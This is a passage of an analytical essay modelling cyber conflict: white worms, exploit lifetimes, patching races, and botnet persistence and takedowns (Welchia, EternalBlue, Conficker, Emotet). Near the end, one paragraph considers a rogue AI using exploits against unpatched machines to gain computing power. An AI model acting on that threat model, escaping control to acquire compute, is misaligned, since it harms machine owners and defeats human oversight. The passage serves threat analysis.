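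Networks with separate clusters can also end in a stable split. Suppose the threshold is one half and every machine has at least 80% of its links inside its own cluster. In a cluster where 70% of machines are defended, at least 56% of each machine's neighbours are defended on average (0.7 × 0.8), so the defenders take that cluster. By the same calculation, the attacker takes a cluster where 70% of machines are compromised. Each side holds its own part of the network indefinitely, and a defended majority in one company doesn't help another company.

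Xu and colleagues' equations for average probabilities leave out chance, which shifts the thresholds in their simulations. Thresholds below one half are lower than the equations predict, and those above one half are usually higher. Chance therefore usually adds to the advantage of the side that the threshold already favours. The gap between the equations and the simulations shrinks as machines have more links.

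### Well-connected machines

It also matters which machines a side holds. Xu and colleagues found that holding the best-connected machines brought a substantial benefit in a network with a few large hubs, but little in one where all machines have a similar number of links. They measured the share of all links that lead to defended machines, with a threshold of one half. In the network with hubs, the defenders won with 45% of the links and lost with 35%. In the even network, they won with 52% and lost with 45%.

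Since hubs have many links, a side can hold half of the links with far fewer than half of the machines. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the share of machines it needs when its chance of holding a machine is proportional to the machine's number of links. For a network like their simulated one, with between two and 120 links per machine, the formula gives about 17%. That is too low, because it assigns the largest hubs a probability above 1, and capping the probabilities at 1 raises the share to about 27%. If the attacker held the hubs instead, the defenders would need about 73%. An attacker that starts with just over a quarter of the machines, weighted toward the hubs, could therefore beat a defender with the rest, if the model's form is right.

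In *Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena*, Zheng, Lu and Xu (2015) let attack and defence spread over different networks and let the two sides' powers vary independently. They found that the defended share can oscillate without settling, or become chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until prediction is impossible. Neither can happen in the well-mixed model, whose whole state is a single number.

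Their example of chaos is not very convincing. It uses a defence power of 4x − 4x² and an attack power of ν²(x − ½)², and chaos appears when ν is above 5. But when all of a machine's neighbours are defended, x is 1, so the defence power is zero and the attack power is as high as if all the neighbours were compromised. Zheng and colleagues state that attack power must be zero in this case, because no neighbour is compromised and able to attack. The example shows that such equations can produce chaos, but gives little reason to expect it in a real network.

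In a more plausible example from the paper, defence power is 2x − 2x² and attack power is 1 − x, and the two sides settle at half of the machines each. Defence power falls once more than half of the neighbours are defended, which could happen if owners stop looking for intruders when the network seems safe.

### Does a network favour the attacker?

Xu and colleagues argue that a network amplifies attack but not ordinary defence. An infected machine can attack along all its links, so more links mean more infections. A virus scanner cleans only the machine it runs on, and extra links don't help it. In a network version of the SIS model, an infection is sure to die out if

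(spreading rate per link) × λ < (cleaning rate)

where λ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, equals the number of links per machine if all machines have the same number. Suppose the spreading rate is 0.02 an hour per link. With ten links per machine, owners must clean more than 20% of infected machines an hour. With 40 links, they must clean more than 80%.

Xu and colleagues' results for active defence contain no such factor, and they conclude that defence which itself spreads removes the attacker's advantage. But this conclusion is partly built into the model. The combat-power function depends on the fraction of a machine's neighbours that each side holds, not on their number. A machine with one compromised neighbour out of ten is attacked as often as one with ten out of 100, so additional links can't amplify the spread. If the ordinary SIS model also used fractions,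 1 would replace λ, and the attacker's advantage would disappear without any active defence.

A weaker version of the claim does hold, which is that defence that spreads stops extra connections from helping the attacker alone, provided that defenders can use the same connections. In the model of Lu and colleagues, doubling the number of contacts doubles both α_B and α_R, so the same side wins, but twice as fast. If machines are instead cleaned at a fixed rate, doubling the contacts doubles only the attacker's rate and can turn a dying infection into an outbreak.

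### Welchia and Blaster

Something close to a white worm had appeared ten years before these models. Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in Windows on 16 July 2003. The Blaster worm, which exploited that flaw, began spreading on 11 August, at first doubling about every nine minutes, and infected more than 100,000 machines within a week. Another worm, which security companies named Welchia or Nachi, appeared on 18 August. It entered machines through the same flaw and could enter some through an older one. Bekker (2003) reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* that it tried to remove Blaster and download Microsoft's patch.

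Welchia installed the patch, so Blaster could not return through the same flaw. The conversion models leave out this advantage because they assume a recovered machine is as vulnerable as before. Welchia also depended on Blaster leaving the flaw open, and an intruder that closed the flaw behind itself would have kept Welchia out.

But Welchia appeared a week after Blaster. Early in an outbreak that doubles every nine minutes, a one-hour delay leaves an equally fast white worm outnumbered about 100 to one. By the time Welchia appeared, Blaster's activity had fallen for about four days, roughly halving every 12 hours, and had then levelled off. Owners had presumably caused most of this decline by cleaning or disconnecting their machines. Blaster was still infecting new machines a year later. Welchia may have patched many machines, but there is little sign that it ended the outbreak.

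The harm it did is easier to see. Many of its problems came from traffic:

- Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* describes corporate networks that failed because too many PCs were downloading the patch at once.
- At Air Canada and several other companies, computer systems slowed to a crawl. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reported that in some cases Welchia caused nearly as many problems as Blaster.
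- The US State Department confirmed that Welchia had temporarily crippled the system it used to screen visa applicants. According to Naraine (2003), in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, the department cut off communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it disinfected the network.
- The US Navy's unclassified network also shut down, although Blaster had not infected it, according to the vendor blog Smarter MSP.

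The conversion models assume that searching for compromised machines puts no burden on the network. Welchia's searches, however, slowed networks that had no infection to remove, and the security company Symantec warned that the worm also made machines unstable. Johanns, writing on the same vendor blog, adds that the worm worked only on the English, Korean and Chinese versions of Windows. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* reported that a later variant exploited two additional flaws to enter machines and removed files left by another worm, MyDoom.

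The most basic objection is that Welchia's author had no permission to change other people's computers. Entering a computer without authorisation is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder installs a patch. Owners may also have practical reasons to refuse a patch, because they need to test it first or can't let a restart interrupt the machine. And from the owner's point of view, Welchia replaced one intruder with another, less hostile one.

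Zheng and colleagues propose restrictions that would avoid much of this. A white worm should stay inside networks the defender is responsible for. Computers should run it only if it carries a valid digital signature, and firewalls should stop it from leaving those networks. They also warn against striking back at the source of an attack, since the attacking machine may belong to another victim.

These restrictions are sensible, but they restore some of the attacker's advantage. The white worm has to stop at the edge of its owner's network, which a malicious worm can cross. If 100 companies each run such a defence, a company whose machines are all compromised can't get help from the other 99, however many defended machines they have. It has to clean a few machines by hand to restart its own defence. Agreements between owners could let a trusted white worm cross between networks, but a flaw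 in that worm or a stolen signing key would then endanger all their networks.

### Taking back a machine without knowing who controls it

All the models so far assume that everyone knows which machines are compromised, or at least what share are. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents a game that drops this assumption. It was motivated by attackers who take over a system completely without its owner noticing, and may even steal the secret keys that protect it.

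FlipIt has two players, an attacker and a defender, and one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either player can move at any time. Each move carries a fixed penalty and leaves that player in control of the resource, whoever held it before. Players can't see who is in control until they move. Each player tries to control the resource for as much of the time as possible with as few moves as possible.

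Suppose an owner reinstalls a computer every 30 days and an attacker breaks in every 60 days, on uncoordinated schedules. After each break-in, the attacker keeps control until the next reinstallation, which is 15 days away on average. The attacker therefore controls the computer for an average of 15 days out of every 60, or 25% of the time. Reinstalling every 15 days would cut that share to 12.5% but double the owner's costs.

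If the attacker breaks in every ten days and the owner reinstalls every 30, the owner keeps control for only five days after each reinstallation, or 17% of the time. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *FlipIt* (2012) notes that even simple versions of the game can be difficult to analyse, and the game has many variants for different situations.

Not knowing who is in control makes defence more expensive. In the first example, the owner reinstalls the computer twice for every break-in, so half of the reinstallations remove nothing. An owner who could detect break-ins would save that money and could respond sooner. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game to resetting passwords, replacing cryptographic keys and refreshing virtual machines. An owner can do each of these on a schedule, without first finding evidence of an intruder.

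*FlipThem* extends the game to several resources. The simplest way to do this is to play FlipIt separately on each of 1,000 computers. Suppose owners reinstall each one at random times, every 30 days on average, and the attacker breaks into each one every 60 days on average. The defended share i then follows

di/dt = (1 − i)/30 − i/60

and settles at two thirds, whether the defenders start with 10% or 100% of the machines. The remaining difference from two thirds halves about every 14 days. Neither side wins everything because the machines it holds don't help it to take more. A starting majority has no lasting value here, and a side can increase its share only by moving more often or making its opponent move less often.

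This probably describes an organisation that rebuilds its machines from a clean copy on a schedule better than it describes two competing worms. If machines do recruit others, hidden control can also mislead the defender about who is winning. A defender that counts 60% of the machines as its own may believe it is safely above a threshold of one half. But if the attacker secretly controls a fifth of those machines, the defender's true share is 48%, and in a Type I or II network it is losing.

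## Are exploits used up?

The conversion models give each side a constant power to capture machines, as if an exploit worked as well on the thousandth machine as on the first. Many writers on cyber conflict assume instead that a cyber weapon works only once. Either assumption can be roughly right, depending on what the attacker wants and how quickly the targets respond.

### Copying, exposure, decay and rediscovery

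The attacker who took over 40 Almanac machines needed only one exploit, because they could copy the code, run it against all 40 at the same time, and still have it afterwards. This makes the exploit non-rival, like a recipe. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) applies the same term to vulnerabilities.

An exploit can still lose its value in three ways. The first is exposure, in which defenders work out from the traces of an intrusion how the intruder got in. The second is decay, in which a new version of the software removes the flaw, even if the maker never noticed the flaw and nobody used the exploit. The third is what security researchers call rediscovery, in which somebody else finds the same flaw and reports it, sells it or uses it.

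Ammunition has rough counterparts to all three. Explosives deteriorate in storage, an enemy who recovers fragments of a new shell can build thicker armour, and a rival's engineers may come up with the same design. But an army can fire each shell only once, while an attacker can copy an exploit freely and try it on every machine that has the flaw.

Copying also weakens exposure as a protection, because exposure doesn't protect machines already taken. Suppose each intrusion into an Almanac machine has a 1% chance of exposing the exploit. An attacker who enters the machines one at a time, and has to stop once the exploit is known, takes about 100 on average. An attacker who instead enters all 1,000 at once will almost certainly expose the exploit, but will already hold all of them.

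### When is it worth using an exploit?

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when someone with a secret way into a rival's computers should use it. They call it a "resource", since it may combine several exploits with other means, such as help from an insider. Each year the owner sees the stakes, meaning how much there is to gain from using the resource now. The owner knows how often high and low stakes occur, but not when they will come.

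Two probabilities describe the resource:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it.

A resource can decay or be rediscovered whether or not its owner uses it. Using it also risks exposing it, so S is normally lower than P.

The owner chooses a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the weight of next year's gains relative to this year's. The value of the resource, V, is then

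V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers the years in which the owner uses the resource, gains G, and has a chance S of keeping it. The second part covers the years in which the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the stakes each year are the roll of a die, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. If S is zero, the resource works only once, like ammunition. An owner who uses it only when the stakes are at least 3 does so in two thirds of years (q = 2/3) and gains 4.5 on average, so

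V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.48) = 3.95

If S is also 0.8, using the resource adds no risk, and the owner can reuse it freely. P − S is then zero, and the best policy is to use it every year, for an average gain of 3.5:

V = 3.5 / 0.28 = 12.5

The table gives the value for every threshold and includes an intermediate case. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the last two columns, and the first follows from their formula.

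| Use it when the stakes are at least | S = 0 (single use) | S = 0.4 | S = 0.8 (free reuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 5.47 | **12.50** |
| 2 | 3.79 | 5.75 | 11.90 |
| 3 | **3.95** | **5.77** | 10.71 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 5.43 | 8.93 |
| 5 | 3.53 | 4.58 | 6.55 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 2.94 | 3.57 |

Real ammunition lasts longer unused than this single-use exploit. If P is 1 and S is still zero, the best threshold rises from 3 to 5, because the owner loses less by waiting.

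Strategists have disagreed about whether the owners of cyber weapons will save them for an emergency or use them quickly before they expire. In this model, either can be right. High persistence favours waiting, while low persistence or high stealth favours using the weapon soon. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six outcomes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the owner of the single-use exploit should wait for one of the top two. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times.

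A post on a University of Kent blog objected that using the model requires guessing some probabilities and measuring things that nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. This is a good reason not to time a real attack with the formula. The general results are more reliable because they depend on which of the probabilities is higher, not on their exact values.

A more important limitation here is that the model includes only one target. An attacker with many targets faces a different S for each, because stealth depends on how alert the target is and how soon it repairs the flaw. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of Chinese military espionage, which continued even though vigilant organisations often discovered it, partly because many other targets had not installed patches for known flaws.

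### How long do unused exploits last?

Persistence is easier to measure than stealth, because researchers can track when each vulnerability in a collection becomes public. Ablon and Bogart did this for RAND, a US research organisation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They studied 207 vulnerabilities from a private research group, spanning 14 years. About 60% were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's, and 35% were in open-source software.

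An exploit in this collection lasted 6.9 years on average after its discovery. According to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a quarter of the vulnerabilities lasted less than 1.5 years, a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, and almost 40% were still publicly unknown. The Intercept (2017) reported that the short-lived exploits ended when a patch fixed the vulnerability or an upgrade made the exploit obsolete. Nothing about a vulnerability predicted how long it would last, and severe ones were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones.

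Rediscovery was slow. CyberScoop reported that others had found 0.87% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. If others had kept finding 5.7% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, they would have found 56% after 14 years, so they may have found the easiest ones first.

These rates don't quite match the average lifetime. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk is the same at every age, about one in seven should expire each year, more than twice the yearly rediscovery rate. Upgrades that remove flaws by accident may explain part of the difference. If so, decay was at least as great a threat to this stockpile as rediscovery.

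Herr and colleagues found much higher rates of rediscovery. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities from the bug records of four open-source projects, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it independently:

| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
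| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the version they had published that July. The revised paper excludes duplicates that Google's testing software generated and repeat reports by the same person. Its rates for Chrome and Firefox are about three percentage points lower.

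The two studies differ most in the first months. After three months, different people had reported the same flaw in 9.5% of cases for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, about 11 and 23 times RAND's 90-day figure.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the samples. RAND's vulnerabilities came from specialists looking for flaws they could exploit, while the browser and Android records cover any serious flaw reported, including those that were easy to find. Bug hunters also compete for rewards, use similar tools and follow each other's work. Herr and colleagues admit that some of the discoveries they counted may not have been fully independent.

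Their method can also miss rediscoveries. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, and criminals seldom report the flaws they find. OpenSSL's low rate is especially doubtful because two teams found its best-known flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other, but the project's records list only one.

RAND's method misses flaws that an adversary finds and keeps secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about how often an adversary finds them in secret. In a talk on the study, Ablon said that comparing several private collections would be ideal, and that the results apply only to similar collections. Herr and colleagues add that accurate dates existed for only 61% of RAND's vulnerabilities, leaving about nine per year.

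The disagreement affects the timing of an attack less than one might expect. In the die example, suppose that the exploit can be used only once and that rediscovery is the only threat to it while it stays unused. With RAND's yearly rate, P is about 0.94 and the best threshold is 4, so the stakes would be high enough to use the exploit in half of all years. With Android's rate, P is 0.78 and the best threshold is 3, so the stakes would be high enough in two thirds of years.

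Rediscovery matters much more for a resource that needs several exploits at once. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four zero-days, and Axelrod and Iliev infer that it probably had low persistence. If the four flaws are rediscovered independently of one another, the chance that all of them remain secret for a year is about 79% at RAND's rate and 37% at Android's. The chance that all four remain usable is lower still, because an upgrade could remove one of them.

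Axelrod and Iliev expect persistence to fall as more people search for flaws. Owners would then use their exploits sooner, and each exploit would be worth less. The same should happen if AI makes searching easier, particularly if attackers and defenders use similar models and find the same flaws.

### Smeets's argument and the replies to it

In a 2017 article, Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued that cyber weapons are transitory, meaning that each can cause harm only for a limited time. As Hall and Rowe (2018) summarise the argument in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a weapon can work from the moment a flaw enters the software until owners patch it, and using the weapon makes it less effective against other targets. How quickly it loses effectiveness depends on the weapon and its targets. A victim notices almost immediately when a weapon stops a whole system, but espionage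 can go unnoticed for much longer.

When an attack has more targets, somebody is likely to discover it sooner, but more of the targets will also be slow to install the patch. Smeets concluded that the short life of cyber weapons favours great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing them.

Hall and Rowe distinguish "single-use" weapons, like a match, from "perishable" ones, like milk, and doubt that most cyber weapons are single-use. After an attack, the victim has to notice it, someone has to find the flaw, the maker has to write and test a patch, and every owner has to install it. The attacker can keep using the exploit until the last of these steps is complete.

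The first step alone can take a long time. Hall and Rowe cite research that found zero-day attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before discovery, with an average of 312 days. That average is hard to reconcile with the idea that an exploit works only once. The true average may be longer, because the researchers could include only attacks that someone eventually discovered.

Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Warfare*, object instead that people who call cyber weapons fragile are judging a whole weapon system by one replaceable part, the exploit. The system also includes a way of spreading and infrastructure for sending it new parts. If a patch blocks one exploit, the attackers can replace it and keep the rest.

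This is convincing for the infrastructure, but it only works for attackers who have another exploit ready. The size of an attacker's stock depends on how many exploits it finds and how long they last. A team that finds ten a year will hold about 69 at a time if they last 6.9 years on average, and only 15 if they last 1.5 years. Smeets's point about great powers therefore still holds despite the objection, because a patch removes only one of such a team's many exploits, while it may leave a smaller group with none.

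### EternalBlue after the patch

Microsoft published a patch for a group of Windows flaws on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency exploit for those flaws. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue.

Exposure did not use up EternalBlue. By then Microsoft knew about the flaws, anyone could read about them, and a free patch was available, but the exploit still worked on every machine whose owner had not installed the patch. On 12 July, four months after the patch and two months after WannaCry made headlines around the world, a scan of 80 million internet addresses found 50,000 systems that were still vulnerable.

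That is only about one address in 1,600, and many of the addresses probably did not belong to Windows machines. EternalBlue was useless to an attacker who wanted the files of one particular company if that company had patched, but an attacker who would accept any computer still had 50,000 to choose from.

After the leak, the agency still had EternalBlue, but so did everybody else. Unlike a stolen artillery shell, which arms one thief and leaves the army with one fewer, a stolen exploit can be copied to arm any number of attackers, and its original owner loses only the secret.

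A patch can help attackers too, because they can use it to find the flaw. Microsoft patched another Windows flaw on 11 November 2014. Someone published an exploit for it the next day, and by 14 November attackers were using it. An owner who waited a week to install that patch was probably in more danger during that week than before the patch came out.

### Patches have to be installed one machine at a time

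A patch is as easy to copy as an exploit, so once Almanac's maker has written one, it can supply the patch to a million machines as easily as to a thousand. But someone still has to install the patch on each machine, and Hall and Rowe write that some organisations turn off automatic updates so that their own staff can test each patch first.

The exploit also has to reach the machines one by one, so the outcome is a race. Suppose attackers enter a fraction a of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, while owners patch a fraction μ of them. With U vulnerable machines left and C compromised ones:

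dU/dt = −(a + μ)U

dC/dt = aU

Of every a + μ machines that leave the vulnerable group, a go to the attackers. Their final share is therefore

a / (a + μ)

In the Almanac example, owners patched 700 of 960 machines in a week, so μ is about 0.19 a day. The attackers end up with 35% of the machines that were vulnerable when the patch came out if a is 0.1, and 84% if a is 1.

This share is the same for a thousand machines as for a million, provided the attackers have enough computers to keep up the rate. Ammunition is different, because 40 shells can destroy at most 40 tanks, however many are in range.

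Attacks sometimes begin before a patch exists. In another case that Hall and Rowe describe, a researcher found a flaw in July 2016 and reported it to Microsoft in October. Attacks began in January 2017, but a patch came out only in April, so μ was zero for the first three months of attacks.

Such delays used to be common. Hall and Rowe cite a study of 46,310 vulnerabilities from 1988 to 2011, which found that by the end of that period makers patched 80% of flaws before disclosing them. Axelrod and Iliev cite the same research as showing that about 30% of disclosed flaws had no patch after a month. The two figures probably describe different years, since patching improved after 2005.

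Some owners install patches far faster than others. About 600,000 websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed when OpenSSL's developers patched it in April 2014. Two months later, owners had patched only half. If the number had kept halving every two months, fewer than ten would have been left by January 2017. A search that month found 199,594 devices still vulnerable. The search counted devices rather than websites, but that can't explain such a large difference.

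A single value of μ is therefore misleading, because some owners install a patch within days or weeks and others apparently never do. An exploit soon stops working on most targets but works on the rest for years, until the owners replace the machines. Against an owner who never patches, EternalBlue's stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's sense is close to 1, even though the exploit is public.

All these cases are from 2017 or earlier. Since then, AI may have shortened both the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit and the time software makers need to write a patch. Neither change would make an owner who neglects patches install them any sooner.

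### When exploits resemble ammunition

Maheux's *Assessing the Intentions and Timing of Malware* (2014) built on Axelrod and Iliev's model by sorting eight pieces of malware into four classes by stealth and persistence. Sorting the situations in which attackers use an exploit is more useful for deciding whether it is used up, since the same exploit may no longer work against one target but still be fully effective against another.

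| Situation | Does using the exploit use it up? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous attack on an organisation that responds quickly | Almost completely, though a single use can hit many machines | The attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations, and the company finished cleaning up within four days |
| Quiet attack on a few targets | Slowly, over months or years | Stuxnet avoided detection for 17 months |
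| Attack on many machines at once, before a patch exists | Only after the attacker has taken them | An attacker who enters all 1,000 Almanac machines at once |
| Attack through a known flaw on machines without the patch | Hardly at all | EternalBlue, Heartbleed |
| No attack, because the owner is saving the exploit | No, but it may still lose its value | The quarter of RAND's vulnerabilities that did not survive 1.5 years |

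The comparison with ammunition works best in the first situation, where the attacker needs access to one particular organisation and will probably get only one chance. A rogue AI seeking more computing power would be less restricted, because it could use any machine capable of running it. It might find plenty of unpatched machines, as WannaCry did. But a few large companies own most of the chips that can run a leading AI model, and they probably patch faster than the average owner. An exploit that the AI had already exposed elsewhere might stop working against them within days.

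## Are compromised machines used up?

An attacker can copy an exploit as often as they like, but a compromised host is a single computer, and the attacker loses it if its owner cleans it. In this respect a host is more like a soldier than an exploit is. But a dead soldier is lost to both sides, while a cleaned computer goes back to work for its owner, and the same attacker may compromise it again.

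### Soldiers, territory and stolen tools

Captured territory and stolen tools share other features with a compromised host:

| | Can its holder lose it? | Can the other side retake it? | Can two captors use it at once? | Can it be turned against its captor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Yes, often for good | Only a prisoner | No | Seldom |
| Captured territory | Yes, but it still exists | Yes | Only by dividing it | Yes, if the residents resist |
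| Stolen tool | Yes | Yes | No, they have to take turns | Yes, by whoever holds it next |
| Compromised host | Yes, if the owner cleans or disconnects it | Yes, many times | Yes, even without knowing of each other | Yes, through the channel that carries the captor's orders |

Sharing is the most unusual of these features. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared the machines infected by the Conficker worm with those in GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet. Of the 1.9 million internet addresses that appeared in the GameoverZeus records over six weeks in late 2014, 15% also appeared in Conficker's. Addresses are an imperfect way to count machines, because several machines can share one and a machine's address can change. Comparing the records day by day gave an overlap of 6%.

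Some intruders share machines on purpose. The security company Mandiant (2026) reports hand-offs, in which one group breaks in and passes the access to another. Adding up several attackers' botnets would therefore count some machines more than once.

Conficker also shows how defenders can use captured machines against the attacker. Infected machines checked 250 new web addresses for orders every day, and the worm's creators needed to register only one of them to reach the machines. Defenders worked out the list in advance, registered the addresses themselves and pointed them to their own server, known as a sinkhole. The infected machines then connected to that server, so the defenders could see where most of the machines were.

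### Processor time

Unlike an exploit, a host's processor time is rival. If one intruder uses all of it, none is left for a second intruder or for the owner.

Suppose an intruder uses a share u of a host's processor time. Each day, the owner has a chance c of removing the intruder for reasons unrelated to how much it uses, such as replacing the computer, and a further chance ku because of the heavy use. The intruder then stays for 1/(c + ku) days on average, and the total processor time it gets is

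W = u/(c + ku)

If c is zero, W is 1/k whatever the value of u. The host is then like a tank of fuel, which yields the same amount of work whether the intruder uses it quickly or slowly. With an invented k of 4% a day, W is 25 days of full processor time.

If c is 1% a day, the intruder gets 20 days of processor time from a host by using it fully, but only about 7 by using a tenth of it. Using a tenth keeps each machine for 71 days instead of 20, so the intruder would have more hosts at any time but get less total work from them. Partial use can yield more if the risk of owners noticing rises faster than in proportion to use. With ku² in place of ku, using half of the processor yields 25 days, compared with 20 at full use.

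So the number of hosts an attacker holds can rise because the attacker is barely using them.

### Conficker's long decline

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. A version released in December 2008 could also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords on shared folders. The sinkhole cut most infected machines off from the worm's creators early in 2009, but the worm could spread without their instructions, and the number of infected machines kept rising until about the end of 2010.

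Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to study how fast 62 countries got rid of the Conficker worm. They counted unique internet addresses per hour, because weekly counts would have exaggerated infections in countries like Germany, where home connections typically got a new address every day. They fitted each country's counts with a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a constant percentage each week.

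In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. At that rate it halves about every 77 weeks, and roughly 17% of the peak was left when the records ended. The number fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected six years after the patch came out.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national campaigns to tell owners about infections and help them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries did better. Infections there grew and declined at much the same rates as elsewhere, and the difference in rates of decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). Infections peaked at fairly low levels in these countries, but they also did so in similarly wealthy countries without campaigns.

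The test compared so few campaigns that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because the sinkhole had made it seem harmless. Two North American providers that notified customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Infections at both providers peaked at relatively low levels. Finland, which has had a system for notifying owners since 2005, has had consistently low infection rates. The results show that the campaigns didn't remove Conficker any faster, but they are weaker evidence that notifying owners can't work.

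Other differences between countries mattered more. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with little, after controlling for technological development and the use of vulnerable Windows versions. Users of unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of those old Windows versions, so much of the apparent cleanup may have been people replacing their computers.

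### Two explanations for the same curve

We can't tell from a decline of 37% a year how long each infection lasted. Owners may have cleaned machines quickly while the worm kept reinfecting them, or they may have cleaned very few.

Märtens, Asghari and colleagues, in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution*, fitted a model with reinfection to the same records. It is the basic SIS equation with a cleaning rate δ(t) that can change over time:

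dy/dt = βr y(1 − y) − δ(t) y

Here y is the infected share of vulnerable machines, β the infection rate per contact, and r the number of other machines each one contacts. Märtens and colleagues kept β constant because the worm's creators had lost control of it and could no longer improve it. They let δ(t) vary because it depends on patches, removal tools and how often people replace their computers.

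The model fitted the worldwide curve with an adjusted R² of 0.99. An ordinary SIR model, in which no machine is infected twice, did equally well with one parameter fewer. Letting the cleaning rate change helped more for individual countries and networks, where infections sometimes levelled off or rose again. The most flexible version fitted worse than SIR in only three of 40 countries.

The two models imply very different durations of infection for individual machines. From the values that Märtens and colleagues report for their preferred version, δ at the end of the period works out at about 10 per 280 weeks, so an infection would last about 28 weeks. If there were no reinfection, a decline of 0.9% a week would mean that infections lasted about 111 weeks on average.

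Neither figure is reliable. Nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable, so Märtens and colleagues set the infected share at the peak to 90%. Their fitted values also make δ negative for about the first 37 weeks, which is impossible for a cleaning rate. The model describes the curve well, but it can't show what owners were doing. Märtens and colleagues warn that different combinations of parameters can produce similar curves, which makes it nearly impossible to draw security lessons from them with confidence.

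There is more direct evidence for Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, tracks individual infections by the identification number that each one gets. Half of the infections lasted less than 10.4 hours, but a few lasted for months, which raised the average to about 49 hours. Yet the botnet stayed at around 12,500 devices a day during 2025. If the average duration and the daily count describe the same population, Mozi must infect about 6,000 devices a day to replace its losses, and it has probably infected many of them before.

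A botnet can therefore last for years even if most of its infections last less than a day.

### Cutting off a botnet and cleaning it

Defenders can attack a botnet by cleaning its machines or by cutting them off from whoever controls them. Cutting them off is usually much faster, because a few servers may control hundreds of thousands of machines. But the machines remain infected, and their owners still don't know it.

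Police in several countries used both methods against Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold access to other criminals. The police took over its servers in January 2021. About 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected since April 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own, which the infected machines downloaded as a routine update. The file stopped Emotet's operators from contacting the machines, but it did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

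On 25 April, the police also had Emotet uninstalled from all the machines they could reach. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), this effectively wiped out the botnet. Emotet came back in mid-November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on machines TrickBot already controlled.

TrickBot had also survived a takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims after the takedown, from November 2020 onwards. The police had taken Emotet's machines, but not its operators' partners or their ability to write new malware.

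The recovery was partial. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries between November 2021 and early March 2022, about 8% of the earlier 1.6 million. The two counts cover different periods and use different methods, so the percentage is rough. The number of control servers recovered much faster, to about 200 over those months, compared with more than 300 in May 2019. In early March, the count of active machines suddenly dropped to 2,855 and had risen to only 6,435 by the time Black Lotus Labs published its figures.

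After the sinkhole, Conficker's creators had almost no control over the machines, but the machines remained infected and open to other attackers. Machines that had TrickBot as well as Emotet remained under criminal control even after the mass uninstall removed Emotet. To regain lasting control of a machine, its owner has to remove every intruder and fix the weakness that let them in.

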